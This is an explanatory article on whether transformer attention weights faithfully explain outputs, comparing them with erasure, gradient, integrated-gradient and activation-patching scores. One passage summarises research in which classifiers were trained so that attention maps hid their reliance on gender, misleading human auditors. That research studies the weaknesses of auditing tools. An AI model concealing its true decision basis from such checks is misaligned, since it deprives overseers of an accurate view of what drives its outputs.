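# Attention as an explanation of transformer behaviour, tested against erasure, gradients and patching

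## What the comparisons are meant to find out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Their characteristic component is attention, which lets the computation at one word draw on other words in the text. Attention produces numbers called attention weights, and people who want to know why a model gave a certain output often display them as a heat map, with darker shading on words with larger weights. Readers naturally take the dark words to be the ones the model used. Researchers have been testing that interpretation since about 2019, mostly by comparing attention weights with other measurements of what the output depended on.

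### How a transformer gathers information

Transformers work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Most language models learn by next-token prediction, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as estimating which token is most likely to follow a given sequence. BERT, a Google model from 2018 used in many of the older experiments, instead takes in a whole sentence at once and is often used to classify text, for instance by sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

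*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. This vector starts the residual stream at that position. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result to it. A layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

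```
token → embedding → residual stream → unembedding → logits
                      ↑ layer 1 adds: output of heads, then of MLP
                      ↑ layer 2 adds: output of heads, then of MLP
                      ↑ ... and so on to the last layer
```

Only the heads move information between positions. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". To favour "are" over "is", it needs to have at "cabinet" the information that the subject is plural, and that information starts out at "keys". A head can bring it over in three steps:

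1. The head computes a value vector for each position from the residual stream there. This is the content it could pass on.
2. It scores how well each position matches what "cabinet" calls for, and converts the scores into attention weights: shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each value vector by its weight, sums the results, transforms the sum once more and adds it to the residual stream at "cabinet".

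In symbols, with x_j for the residual stream at position j, A_ij for the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O for two matrices that the model learns in training:

```
head output at i = W_O · Σ_j ( A_ij · W_V · x_j )
```

Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable parts. The weights A determine where information comes from, while the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from there and what it adds at the destination. A heat map of attention weights shows only A. If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to a token whose transformed value vector has length 1, and 0.2 to a token whose vector has length 10, the second token contributes more, because the contributions have lengths 0.8 and 2.

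The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single sentence. Anyone who wants one heat map must pick a head or combine several. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller technical introduction to how these models work.

### How the weights came to serve as explanations

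Attention began in machine translation, before transformers existed. Translation networks at the time had a weakness: they encoded every source sentence as a single vector of fixed size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, addressed this by keeping a vector for each source word and computing a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. They also plotted the weights and read them as showing which source positions mattered most for each output word. In one plot, the weights for "zone économique européenne" run backwards over "European Economic Area", as French word order requires. Plots like this made the weights look like an explanation, and other researchers began to read attention weights in classifiers the same way. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected that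 nobody had formally tested the assumption that the weights explain a model's output, and reported experiments that mostly contradicted it. Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by explanation, and that parts of the experimental design were too weak to support it.

Both sides drew their main conclusions from recurrent networks, an older design that processes words one after another, with a single attention layer on top. This left open how far those conclusions apply to a transformer with 144 heads. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the later literature and found researchers who often did not cite one another and who based their claims on one or two tasks of their own choosing. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based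 Intervention* (2026) still treats the standing of attention weights as contested, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that attention scores may fail to identify the explanation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace a shift in the preferred kind of evidence, from examining attention patterns to changing parts of the model and observing what happens.

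### Did the output depend on the token?

These experiments all test whether the output depended on a token when a head, or the model's attention taken as a whole, put much weight on that token. Wiegreffe and Pinter ask nearly the same question, whether high weights on certain inputs lead the model to its prediction. Here, the output depended on a token if it would have been different had the token been missing or been another one, with everything else the same.

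Before running the test, researchers need to choose how to change the input and which output to measure. A model may respond differently to deleting "dull" from a film review than to replacing it with "brilliant". The output might be the model's final choice, the probability of that choice, or the logit difference between a right answer and a chosen wrong one. The question also covers the converse claim, that low weight on a word means the model does not depend on it. An auditor relies on this claim when concluding that a hiring model ignores gender because the word "she" gets almost no weight.

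*LLMs Explain't* (2026) says that much attention-based work assumes the weights trace the flow of meaningful content through the network. Even if they did, that would not show that the model's output depends on that content. A head may carry information to a position where no later layer uses it, or several heads may carry the same information, so that the contribution of any one of them makes no difference. Elhage and colleagues also found hints that some heads remove what earlier layers had written.

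The flow assumption can also fail because the vector at a position may contain information from other tokens. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell from a biography whether its subject was a man or a woman, using a dataset where pronouns alone determined the label, and penalised attention to the pronouns. They then set the remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero. A recurrent model still got more than 99 percent of cases right, because its recurrent connections had already copied the pronoun information into neighbouring positions. A simpler model that did not mix information between words before the attention step fell to about 50 percent. Transformer layers also mix information between positions, so attention to the position of "surgery" in a late layer is attention to a vector that combines "surgery"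 with whatever earlier layers have added there.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The other confusion is between a heat map that looks sensible to people and one that is right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping these two properties strictly apart. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person would point to, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's output depended on. Their own definition of faithfulness refers to the model's true reasoning process, which nobody can inspect directly; dependence is the part of that process that experiments can test.

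Pruthi and colleagues built an example of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. They took short biographies of physicians and surgeons and removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender became a useful clue to profession. A recurrent classifier reached 96.4 percent accuracy on this data, and 93.3 percent when they removed the gender words. They then retrained it with a penalty that grew with attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". Attention to gender words fell from about 50 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, higher than the model reached without those words.

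Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions from each version, with words highlighted according to attention weight, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66 percent of the predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated weights. They still rated the manipulated highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the original. The highlighted words, including "medicine", were reasonable choices.

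The experiment had only three readers and involved deliberate concealment, so it cannot show how often ordinary attention weights mislead. The accuracy gap of about three points also doesn't show which individual predictions depended on gender. The gap probably understates the reliance on gender words, because a model trained without them learns to use other clues. The concealment also worked beyond recurrent networks. In BERT, the same method cut the largest share of attention that any head gave to gender words from 99.7 percent to less than 0.001 percent, with no real loss of accuracy.

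The mismatch can also arise without any intention to deceive. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports that readers found a model's attention weights sensible in 93.3 percent of cases when the weights were trained directly, compared with 87.9 percent without that training. Yet finding the most influential word by going down the attention ranking took about 17 tries on average, more than checking words in random order. The reverse can also happen. If an accident of the training data had led a sentiment classifier to rely on full stops, a faithful heat map would highlight them, and most people would think the map was broken.

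Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. They also reject better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. A method may be faithful enough for film reviews but useless for question answering, so it is better to ask how faithful it is for a particular model and set of inputs.

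### What counts as the right answer

Measuring a degree of faithfulness requires a standard, and the correct explanation of a model's output is not known. Work on image classifiers shows what can happen without one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts that developers of gradient-based heat maps judged them by eye, and the maps looked convincing. A later test found that most of the methods produced much the same picture for a properly trained model and for one trained on random labels.

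A comparison therefore needs a reference answer: an independent standard against which to judge the importance scores. Researchers have used six kinds.

- Other methods: the experimenter checks whether attention weights rank the tokens in the same order as another importance score does, such as one computed from gradients.
- Deletion: the experimenter removes or masks the tokens with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes.
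- A planted cue: the experimenter builds the data so that a known token settles the answer, and checks whether the scores single it out.
- A human word alignment: people mark which source word each word of a translation corresponds to, and the experimenter checks whether the scores link the same pairs.
- A patched circuit: the experimenter replaces activations inside the model with activations from another run, finds the components that carry a behaviour, and compares the scores with those.
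- An ablated passage of context: the experimenter removes a sentence or document from the text a language model was given and measures how much less probable its original answer becomes.

Deletion, patching and context ablation yield facts about the model, because each measures what the model does after a change. These facts describe the model under that particular change, though, and can miss a dependence. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either one may do almost nothing, so both will look unimportant. Agreement with another method is only indirect evidence about the model, since the other method could be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because the methods disagree that much, a low correlation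 between attention and any one of them is weak evidence against attention.

Planted cues and human alignments show which token a competent solver should use, but a model may solve the task another way. With a planted cue, the experimenter can often check whether the model uses it. In the biography dataset where pronouns determine the label, models scored 100 percent with the pronouns present and at best about 73 percent without them, so the successful models must have used them. However, such data are artificial, and Chaszczewicz notes that a method that recovers the known answer on them may not do as well on real data.

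Human alignments have no such check, and a good translation model may differ from them for sound reasons. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of "the man", which becomes "l'homme" in French. A strict word alignment links "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme". But French has several words for "the", and choosing between them requires knowing the noun. A model that puts weight on "man" while producing "l'" is using a word it needs, yet scoring it against the strict alignment would count that as an error.

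## Three scores built from attention weights

To compare attention with a reference answer, an experimenter has to turn a transformer's many tables of attention weights into one importance score per token. There are three common ways to do this. Raw attention uses the weights as they are. Norm-weighted attention also accounts for the vectors the weights multiply. Rollout combines the tables of successive layers. All three need only an ordinary run of the model, without gradients or altered inputs.

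### Weights and vector lengths

Take a destination position i, such as the last position in a text that a model has to continue. The raw attention score of token j is the weight that i gives to j, usually averaged over the H heads of a layer:

```
one head:   raw(j) = A_ij
one layer:  raw(j) = (1/H) · Σ_h A_ij^h
```

This leaves out the value vectors.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that each token actually contributes. Writing f(x_j) for the transformed value vector W_O · W_V · x_j, and double bars for length, the norm-weighted score is:

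```
one head:   norm(j) = ‖ A_ij · f(x_j) ‖
one layer:  norm(j) = ‖ Σ_h A_ij^h · f^h(x_j) ‖
```

If all transformed vectors in a head had the same length, the norm-weighted score would rank tokens exactly as raw attention does. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 percent around their mean. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), whereas attention weights hardly varied with word frequency (0.06). For the separator token that BERT places after each passage, large weights coincided with short vectors, which is typical of an attention sink, a token that draws much attention but contributes little. In a translation model, the norm-weighted scores also matched human word alignments more closely than the attention weights did.

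### An example with three tokens

The length of a contribution vector measures its size but not its direction. Suppose one head gathers information from an end marker E and two words, B and C. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vectors have two coordinates. The rest of the model converts the first coordinate directly into the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and the second coordinate has no effect on that difference.

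| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Contribution | Length | Effect on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | (3, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Raw attention ranks E first. Norm-weighted attention ranks B first, scoring it 0.40, compared with 0.30 for C and 0.07 for E. Yet C supplies 0.30 of the total logit difference of 0.37, and B supplies none. Norm-weighted attention correctly gives E a low score, since E contributes little, but it cannot show that B's large contribution is irrelevant to this answer, though B might matter a lot for a different one.

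A vector's length also doesn't show the sign of its contribution. If C's vector were (−3, 0), its length and norm-weighted score would stay the same, but the logit difference would drop from 0.37 to −0.23 and the model would prefer the wrong answer.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object to plain lengths for a related reason, and because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate them. Their method, ALTI, scores a token by how close its contribution lies to the summed output of the attention step, so direction counts. In the example, the head's output is (0.37, 0.40). Applying ALTI's formula to this head alone gives B a share of 0.52, C 0.39 and E 0.09, so B still comes first. But ALTI compares each contribution with the whole attention output, and in this case about half of that output has no bearing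 on the answer. To find out which part matters, we have to look at what the model does with the output afterwards.

### Rollout

Raw and norm-weighted attention both describe a single layer. In later layers this creates the problem that each position already holds a mixture of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout to trace such mixtures back to the input. It has three steps:

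1. Average the attention weights over the heads of each layer, which gives one matrix A per layer.
2. Mix each A equally with the identity matrix I, in which every position gives all its weight to itself. This term stands for the residual connection, which carries a position's own vector forward.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers together and read off the row for the destination position.

```
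Â_l     = 0.5 · A_l + 0.5 · I
rollout = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · ... · Â_1
```

The multiplication adds up every route by which a token could have reached the destination, weighting each route by the product of the shares along it. For example, in a left-to-right model with two layers and two tokens, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0). The second token's row might be (0.6, 0.4) in both layers.

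```
without the residual term:
  second row of A:  (0.6, 0.4)
  first token:      0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.84

with the residual term:
  second row of Â:  (0.3, 0.7)
  first token:      0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.51
```

In each sum, the left-hand product represents the route where the first token's information moves to the second position in layer 2. The right-hand product represents the route where it moves in layer 1 and then stays there. The attention weights are the same in both calculations, but the residual term lowers the first token's score from 0.84 to 0.51.

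### What the equal residual share assumes

Rollout gives the residual connection a share of one half, which treats attention and the existing vector as equally important in every layer, at every position and for every input. Abnar and Zuidema got this figure by writing a layer's output as V + A · V, where V holds the vectors from the layer below, and rescaling so that the shares add up to 1. This treats the attention output as a weighted average of those vectors, about as large as the vector it is added to. Real heads transform the vectors first, and the result may be much smaller.

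Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the norm-weighted method in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* to cover the residual connection and the normalisation step that rescales the vectors after it. On average, other tokens accounted for about 19 percent of what a layer's attention step passed on in BERT, and 16 percent in the related model RoBERTa. Giving attention and the residual connection equal shares would imply 49 and 48 percent. The measured figure in BERT ranged from about 1 to 61 percent, so no fixed share would be right everywhere.

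The choice of attention's share can reverse a ranking. With a share of 0.2 in the two-token example, the first token would score 0.23, and the second would clearly rank as more important. The first token's score also grows with depth, reaching 0.99 over twelve such layers with equal shares. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on models in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that in left-to-right models it would favour early tokens unless one corrected for how many tokens each position can attend to.

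In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested the equal share on ten left-to-right language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They estimated attention's share in each layer from vector sizes, then computed rollout with no residual term, with the equal share and with the measured share, keeping everything else the same. They compared each result with the average influence of each position on the model's prediction, as measured by gradients. The distance between two profiles ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when one has all the influence at the start of the text and the other has it all at the end. Across three text collections, the mean distance was 0.62 with no residual term, 0.60 with the equal share and 0.09 with the measured share. The distances were nearly the same when they measured influence by blanking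 out tokens instead of taking gradients.

Those figures come from passages of 256 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the fixed half did nearly as well as the measured share for three of the smaller models, with distances of 0.15 to 0.20 compared with 0.14 to 0.16. For the other seven models, the fixed half remained far off, at 0.45 to 0.74. The experiment is strong evidence that equal shares distort the influence of positions in large models. It is much weaker evidence about individual words, because the profiles are averages over many passages, and for five of the models the researchers removed the content of the text from the attention calculation.

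### What rollout still leaves out

Even with a better residual share, ordinary rollout ignores the value vectors, as raw attention does, and its scores have no sign. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that rollout cannot separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel add up instead. They also note that it gives the same scores whichever class one wants to explain, so a film review gets the same map for "positive" as for "negative". Raw and norm-weighted attention at a given position are also the same for every class, because none of the three formulas contains the model's output.

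All three scores also leave out the MLPs, or feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer layer. An MLP's input vector already combines several tokens, and the MLP can amplify one token's contribution and suppress another's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* why we can't just send each token's contribution through the MLP separately and measure the length of the output. Suppose a unit in the MLP passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Contributions of 3 and −2 reach it as a sum of 1, so it outputs 1. Sent through separately, they would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1.

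They therefore divided the MLP's output among the tokens using integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input. They compared the norm-weighted maps before and after the MLP, on a scale where 0 means the ranking stayed the same. The average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, with larger changes in some layers. The residual connection and normalisation partly undid these changes. For these small models, leaving out the MLP seems to be a moderate error on average but a serious one in some layers.

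Some later scores take the output into account by multiplying attention by its gradient. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply each weight by the derivative of the chosen output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over heads. In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) apply rollout to products of this kind instead of to the weights.

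### Choosing layers, heads and a position

Two experiments on "raw attention" may test quite different scores. Chefer and colleagues use the term for the last layer alone, while others average over all layers. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) counted the possible scores for text classifiers in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*. A researcher can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, then do the same with the layers. There are four ways to get scores from the resulting table, such as taking the weights that BERT's classification token gives to the other tokens or the weights they give to it. BERT adds this token at the start of a text, and a classifier normally bases its prediction on the vector there. With 12 heads and 12 layers, there are (2 + 12) × (2 + 12) × 4 = 784 possible scores.

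The choice of layer matters because attention in one layer can change while the rest of the model stays much the same. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a sentiment classifier so that its top-layer attention would match the words people had marked as reasons. On a scale from 0 to 100, the match rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The match for rollout stayed at 27.9, and the match for gradient times input went from 50.7 to 50.6. Someone looking only at top-layer attention would have concluded that the classifier had come to rely on the marked words, while someone using rollout would have seen no change.

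Combining all the layers can work worse than using one. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes using attention weights from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer language model, to decide how much each token should count in further training. Weights from the first and last layers worked better than those from the middle, and rollout did worse than the last layer alone, possibly because it includes the middle layers. These comparisons were based on how well the newly trained model performed, so they do not settle which layer gives the most faithful explanation.

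Averaging attention weights across heads counts each head equally, regardless of how much it adds to the residual stream. It can also hide the pattern of a specialised head. *Thought Anchors* (2025) examines individual heads in the written reasoning of language models and finds some that focus strongly on a few sentences, but cautions that attention weights need not reflect causal links. With norm-weighted attention, the result also depends on whether the heads' vectors are added before their lengths are measured. If one head contributes (0.3, 0) from a token and another contributes (−0.3, 0), adding the vectors first gives a length of 0, whereas averaging the two lengths gives 0.3.

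Having so many options also makes it easy to overstate how well attention explains predictions, by reporting only the best combination. Mylonas and colleagues searched for the best combination separately for each input, using a score that measures how the prediction changes when one token at a time is masked. On that same score, their BERT explanations beat the usual averages by 0.05 to 0.39 across seven datasets. When they instead chose one combination on an initial set of inputs and kept it for later ones, the improvement was below 0.05 on six of the seven. Much of the larger gain therefore came from choosing again for every input. A fair comparison with other methods has to fix the layer, heads and position beforehand, or choose them on separate data.

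## Erasure, gradients and patching as rival scores

To check attention scores, researchers compute a second score, either by changing something and running the model again or by taking derivatives of the output. Taking derivatives requires a backward run, from the output back through the network. The table lists the main methods and how much computation each needs for one output and a text of n tokens.

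| Score | Question it answers | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How does the output change if this token is missing? | n + 1 forward |
| Value zeroing | How does a layer's result at a position change if this token passes on no content? | about n + 1 forward |
| Plain gradient | How sensitive is the output to a tiny change in this token's vector? | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | How much does this token contribute if the model is treated as linear near this input? | 1 forward, 1 backward |
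| SmoothGrad | How sensitive is the output on average for slightly altered inputs? | about 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the change in output between a baseline and this input belongs to this token? | usually 20 to 300 forward and as many backward |
| Activation patching | How does the output change if this component takes its value from another run? | 2 forward, plus 1 per component |
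| Attribution patching | Roughly what would activation patching find? | 2 forward, 1 backward for all components |

### Deleting a token or zeroing its value

Leave-one-out erasure removes or masks one token, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

```
leave-one-out(j) = f(x) − f(x without token j)
```

Here f is the chosen output, such as a logit difference. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied a version of this score to recurrent networks that classified film reviews. Some words got negative scores because the model did better without them. Attention weights cannot show this because they are never negative. One review called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance, and erasing "revelatory" made the correct label, negative, more likely.

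Leave-one-out looks simple, but its results can be surprising even for a single head. In the earlier three-token example, the end marker E and the words B and C had weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and supplied 0.07, 0 and 0.30 of the logit difference of 0.37. If we delete one token, the remaining weights must still add up to 1, so they grow in proportion:

```
delete E:  B 0.67, C 0.33   →  0.67 · 0   + 0.33 · 3 = 1.00
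delete B:  E 0.875, C 0.125 →  0.875 · 0.1 + 0.125 · 3 = 0.46
delete C:  E 0.78, B 0.22   →  0.78 · 0.1 + 0.22 · 0 = 0.08
```

Alternatively, we can leave the token in place with its attention weight and set only its value vector to zero. The two interventions change the logit difference by different amounts:

| Token | Attention weight | Change after deletion | Change after zeroing the value |
|---|---|---|---|
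| E | 0.70 | +0.63 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.09 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

Deleting E raises the logit difference by 0.63, even though E was contributing 0.07 to it. The head computes a weighted average in which E took most of the weight, so deleting E raises C's weight from 0.10 to 0.33. Zeroing E's value instead leaves C's weight at 0.10, and the logit difference falls by only E's 0.07. Both figures are correct, but they measure different changes, since deletion takes E out of the text and zeroing removes only E's contribution while keeping its attention weight.

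How closely attention agrees with an intervention's ranking of the tokens also depends on which intervention we use and whether we count the sign of its effect. If we rank the tokens by the absolute size of the deletion effect, E comes first, as it does in raw attention. If we rank them by how far deletion lowers the logit difference, the order is C, B, E, the reverse of raw attention. Zeroing gives the order C, E, B.

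*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposed value zeroing because deleting a token changes the attention pattern itself. The method uses cosine distance to measure how far the direction of a layer's output vector at a position changes when the token's value is removed. It does not measure the logit difference. Applied to the head's output alone, it gives B 0.32, C 0.16 and E 0.01. B comes first, as it did with norm-weighted attention, even though it has no effect on this answer. The full method also includes the layer's residual connection, normalisation and MLP.

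In a real model, deletion also moves later tokens to new positions and can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training.

### Scores from derivatives

Gradient methods avoid deletion and measure how fast the output changes as a token's embedding changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They approximated the model near a given image by a linear function and scored each pixel by the size of its derivative. A token has a whole vector of derivatives, one for each coordinate of its embedding. The plain gradient score is the length of that vector, or a similar measure of its size. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the coordinate it belongs to and adds up the products:

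```
plain gradient(j)       = ‖ ∂f/∂x_j ‖
gradient times input(j) = x_j · ∂f/∂x_j
```

The plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the vector can disagree as much as deletion and zeroing do. In the three-token example, we can hold the attention weights fixed and differentiate the logit difference with respect to each transformed value vector. The derivatives have lengths 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the plain gradient reproduces raw attention. Multiplying the derivatives by the vectors gives 0.07 for E, 0 for B and 0.30 for C, the same amounts that zeroing removes. A claim that attention agrees or disagrees with "the gradient" therefore means little unless we know which gradient score the experimenter used.

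Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score of 0 wherever the input is 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if an image format encodes black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map, however much the classifier relies on it.

A more general problem is saturation: an input may matter a great deal although the output no longer responds to small changes in it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one input:

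```
f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)
```

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so both gradient scores are 0, even though removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues designed it because they found that derivatives could fluctuate sharply between images that look identical. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies, but they judged the maps by eye because they had no reference answer. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) adds the noise to word embeddings, partly to deal with saturation. Whether that works depends on the amount of noise. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves only about 2 percent of the copies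 below x = 1, where the function slopes, so the average gradient is still about 0.02.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by starting from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information. It averages the derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

```
IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i between x′ and x
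Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)
```

The index i runs over coordinates, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average derivative is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

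The second line of the formula states completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. A computer can only approximate the average with a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check that approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

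Completeness fixes the total of the scores but does not show that each token got the right share. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each input's effect over all orders of switching the inputs on, gives each input 0.5. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them seems somewhat subjective.

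### Choosing a baseline

A black picture is an obvious baseline for images, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, but acknowledge that it does not correspond to any valid text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three other options: the embedding of the mask token that BERT-like models learn to fill in, the embedding of the padding token used to make texts equally long, and the average embedding.

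Ideally the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output for the real text. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports an output of 0.07 for a baseline of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for one of 100 padding tokens. If the output for the real text were 3, the scores would add up to 2.93 with the mask baseline and 1.88 with the padding baseline. Neither baseline worked well for short texts. With a single token, the output was 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding. The paper also replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words, because most points on a straight line don't correspond to any word.

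Most current language models predict text from left to right and never train on a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models have no trained baseline, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model it describes did train on masks, so its developers could use the mask embedding as the baseline.

The choice of baseline can itself make scores disagree with attention. Experimenters often keep special tokens, such as separators and end markers, the same in the baseline and the input. The difference x_i − x′_i is then zero, so the token's score is zero however the model uses it. Raw attention may give the same token most of its weight. A low correlation between the scores and attention would then partly reflect this convention.

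The choice of baseline can turn integrated gradients into leave-one-out. In a variant called sequential integrated gradients, the baseline for each word is the same text with only that word masked. By completeness, the word's score must equal the change in output from masking it. Averaging gradients to get this score takes more computation than masking the word directly.

### Patching activations

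The methods so far mostly score tokens. Activation patching usually scores components inside the model, such as the output of one attention head at one position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The model should continue the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris". The experimenter proceeds as follows:

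1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
3. Measure the change in the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The result depends on the second prompt. Swapping the landmark finds components that carry information about the landmark. It misses components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as any representing that the answer should be a place. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find components that represent the language of the text. In the three-token example, zeroing C's transformed value vector (3, 0) lowered the logit difference by 0.30. Replacing it with (−3, 0) from another prompt lowers the difference by 0.60, while replacing it with (2, 0) lowers it by only 0.10.

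Without a second prompt, an experimenter can overwrite the activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer paired prompts, which allow more precise comparisons and tend to keep the model closer to states it normally reaches. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found many variants of the method in the literature and little agreement on which to use.

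The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose the Colosseum prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted. In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt and inserts a corrupted activation, to see whether the model stops answering "Rome". In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and inserts a clean activation, to see whether that answer returns. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) describes noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency.

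Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example in which noising and denoising find different components. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next MLP responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any of them breaks the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone does not help while "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already contains the combined result.

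Patching every component separately is expensive. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces all of them with one linear estimate:

```
estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient
```

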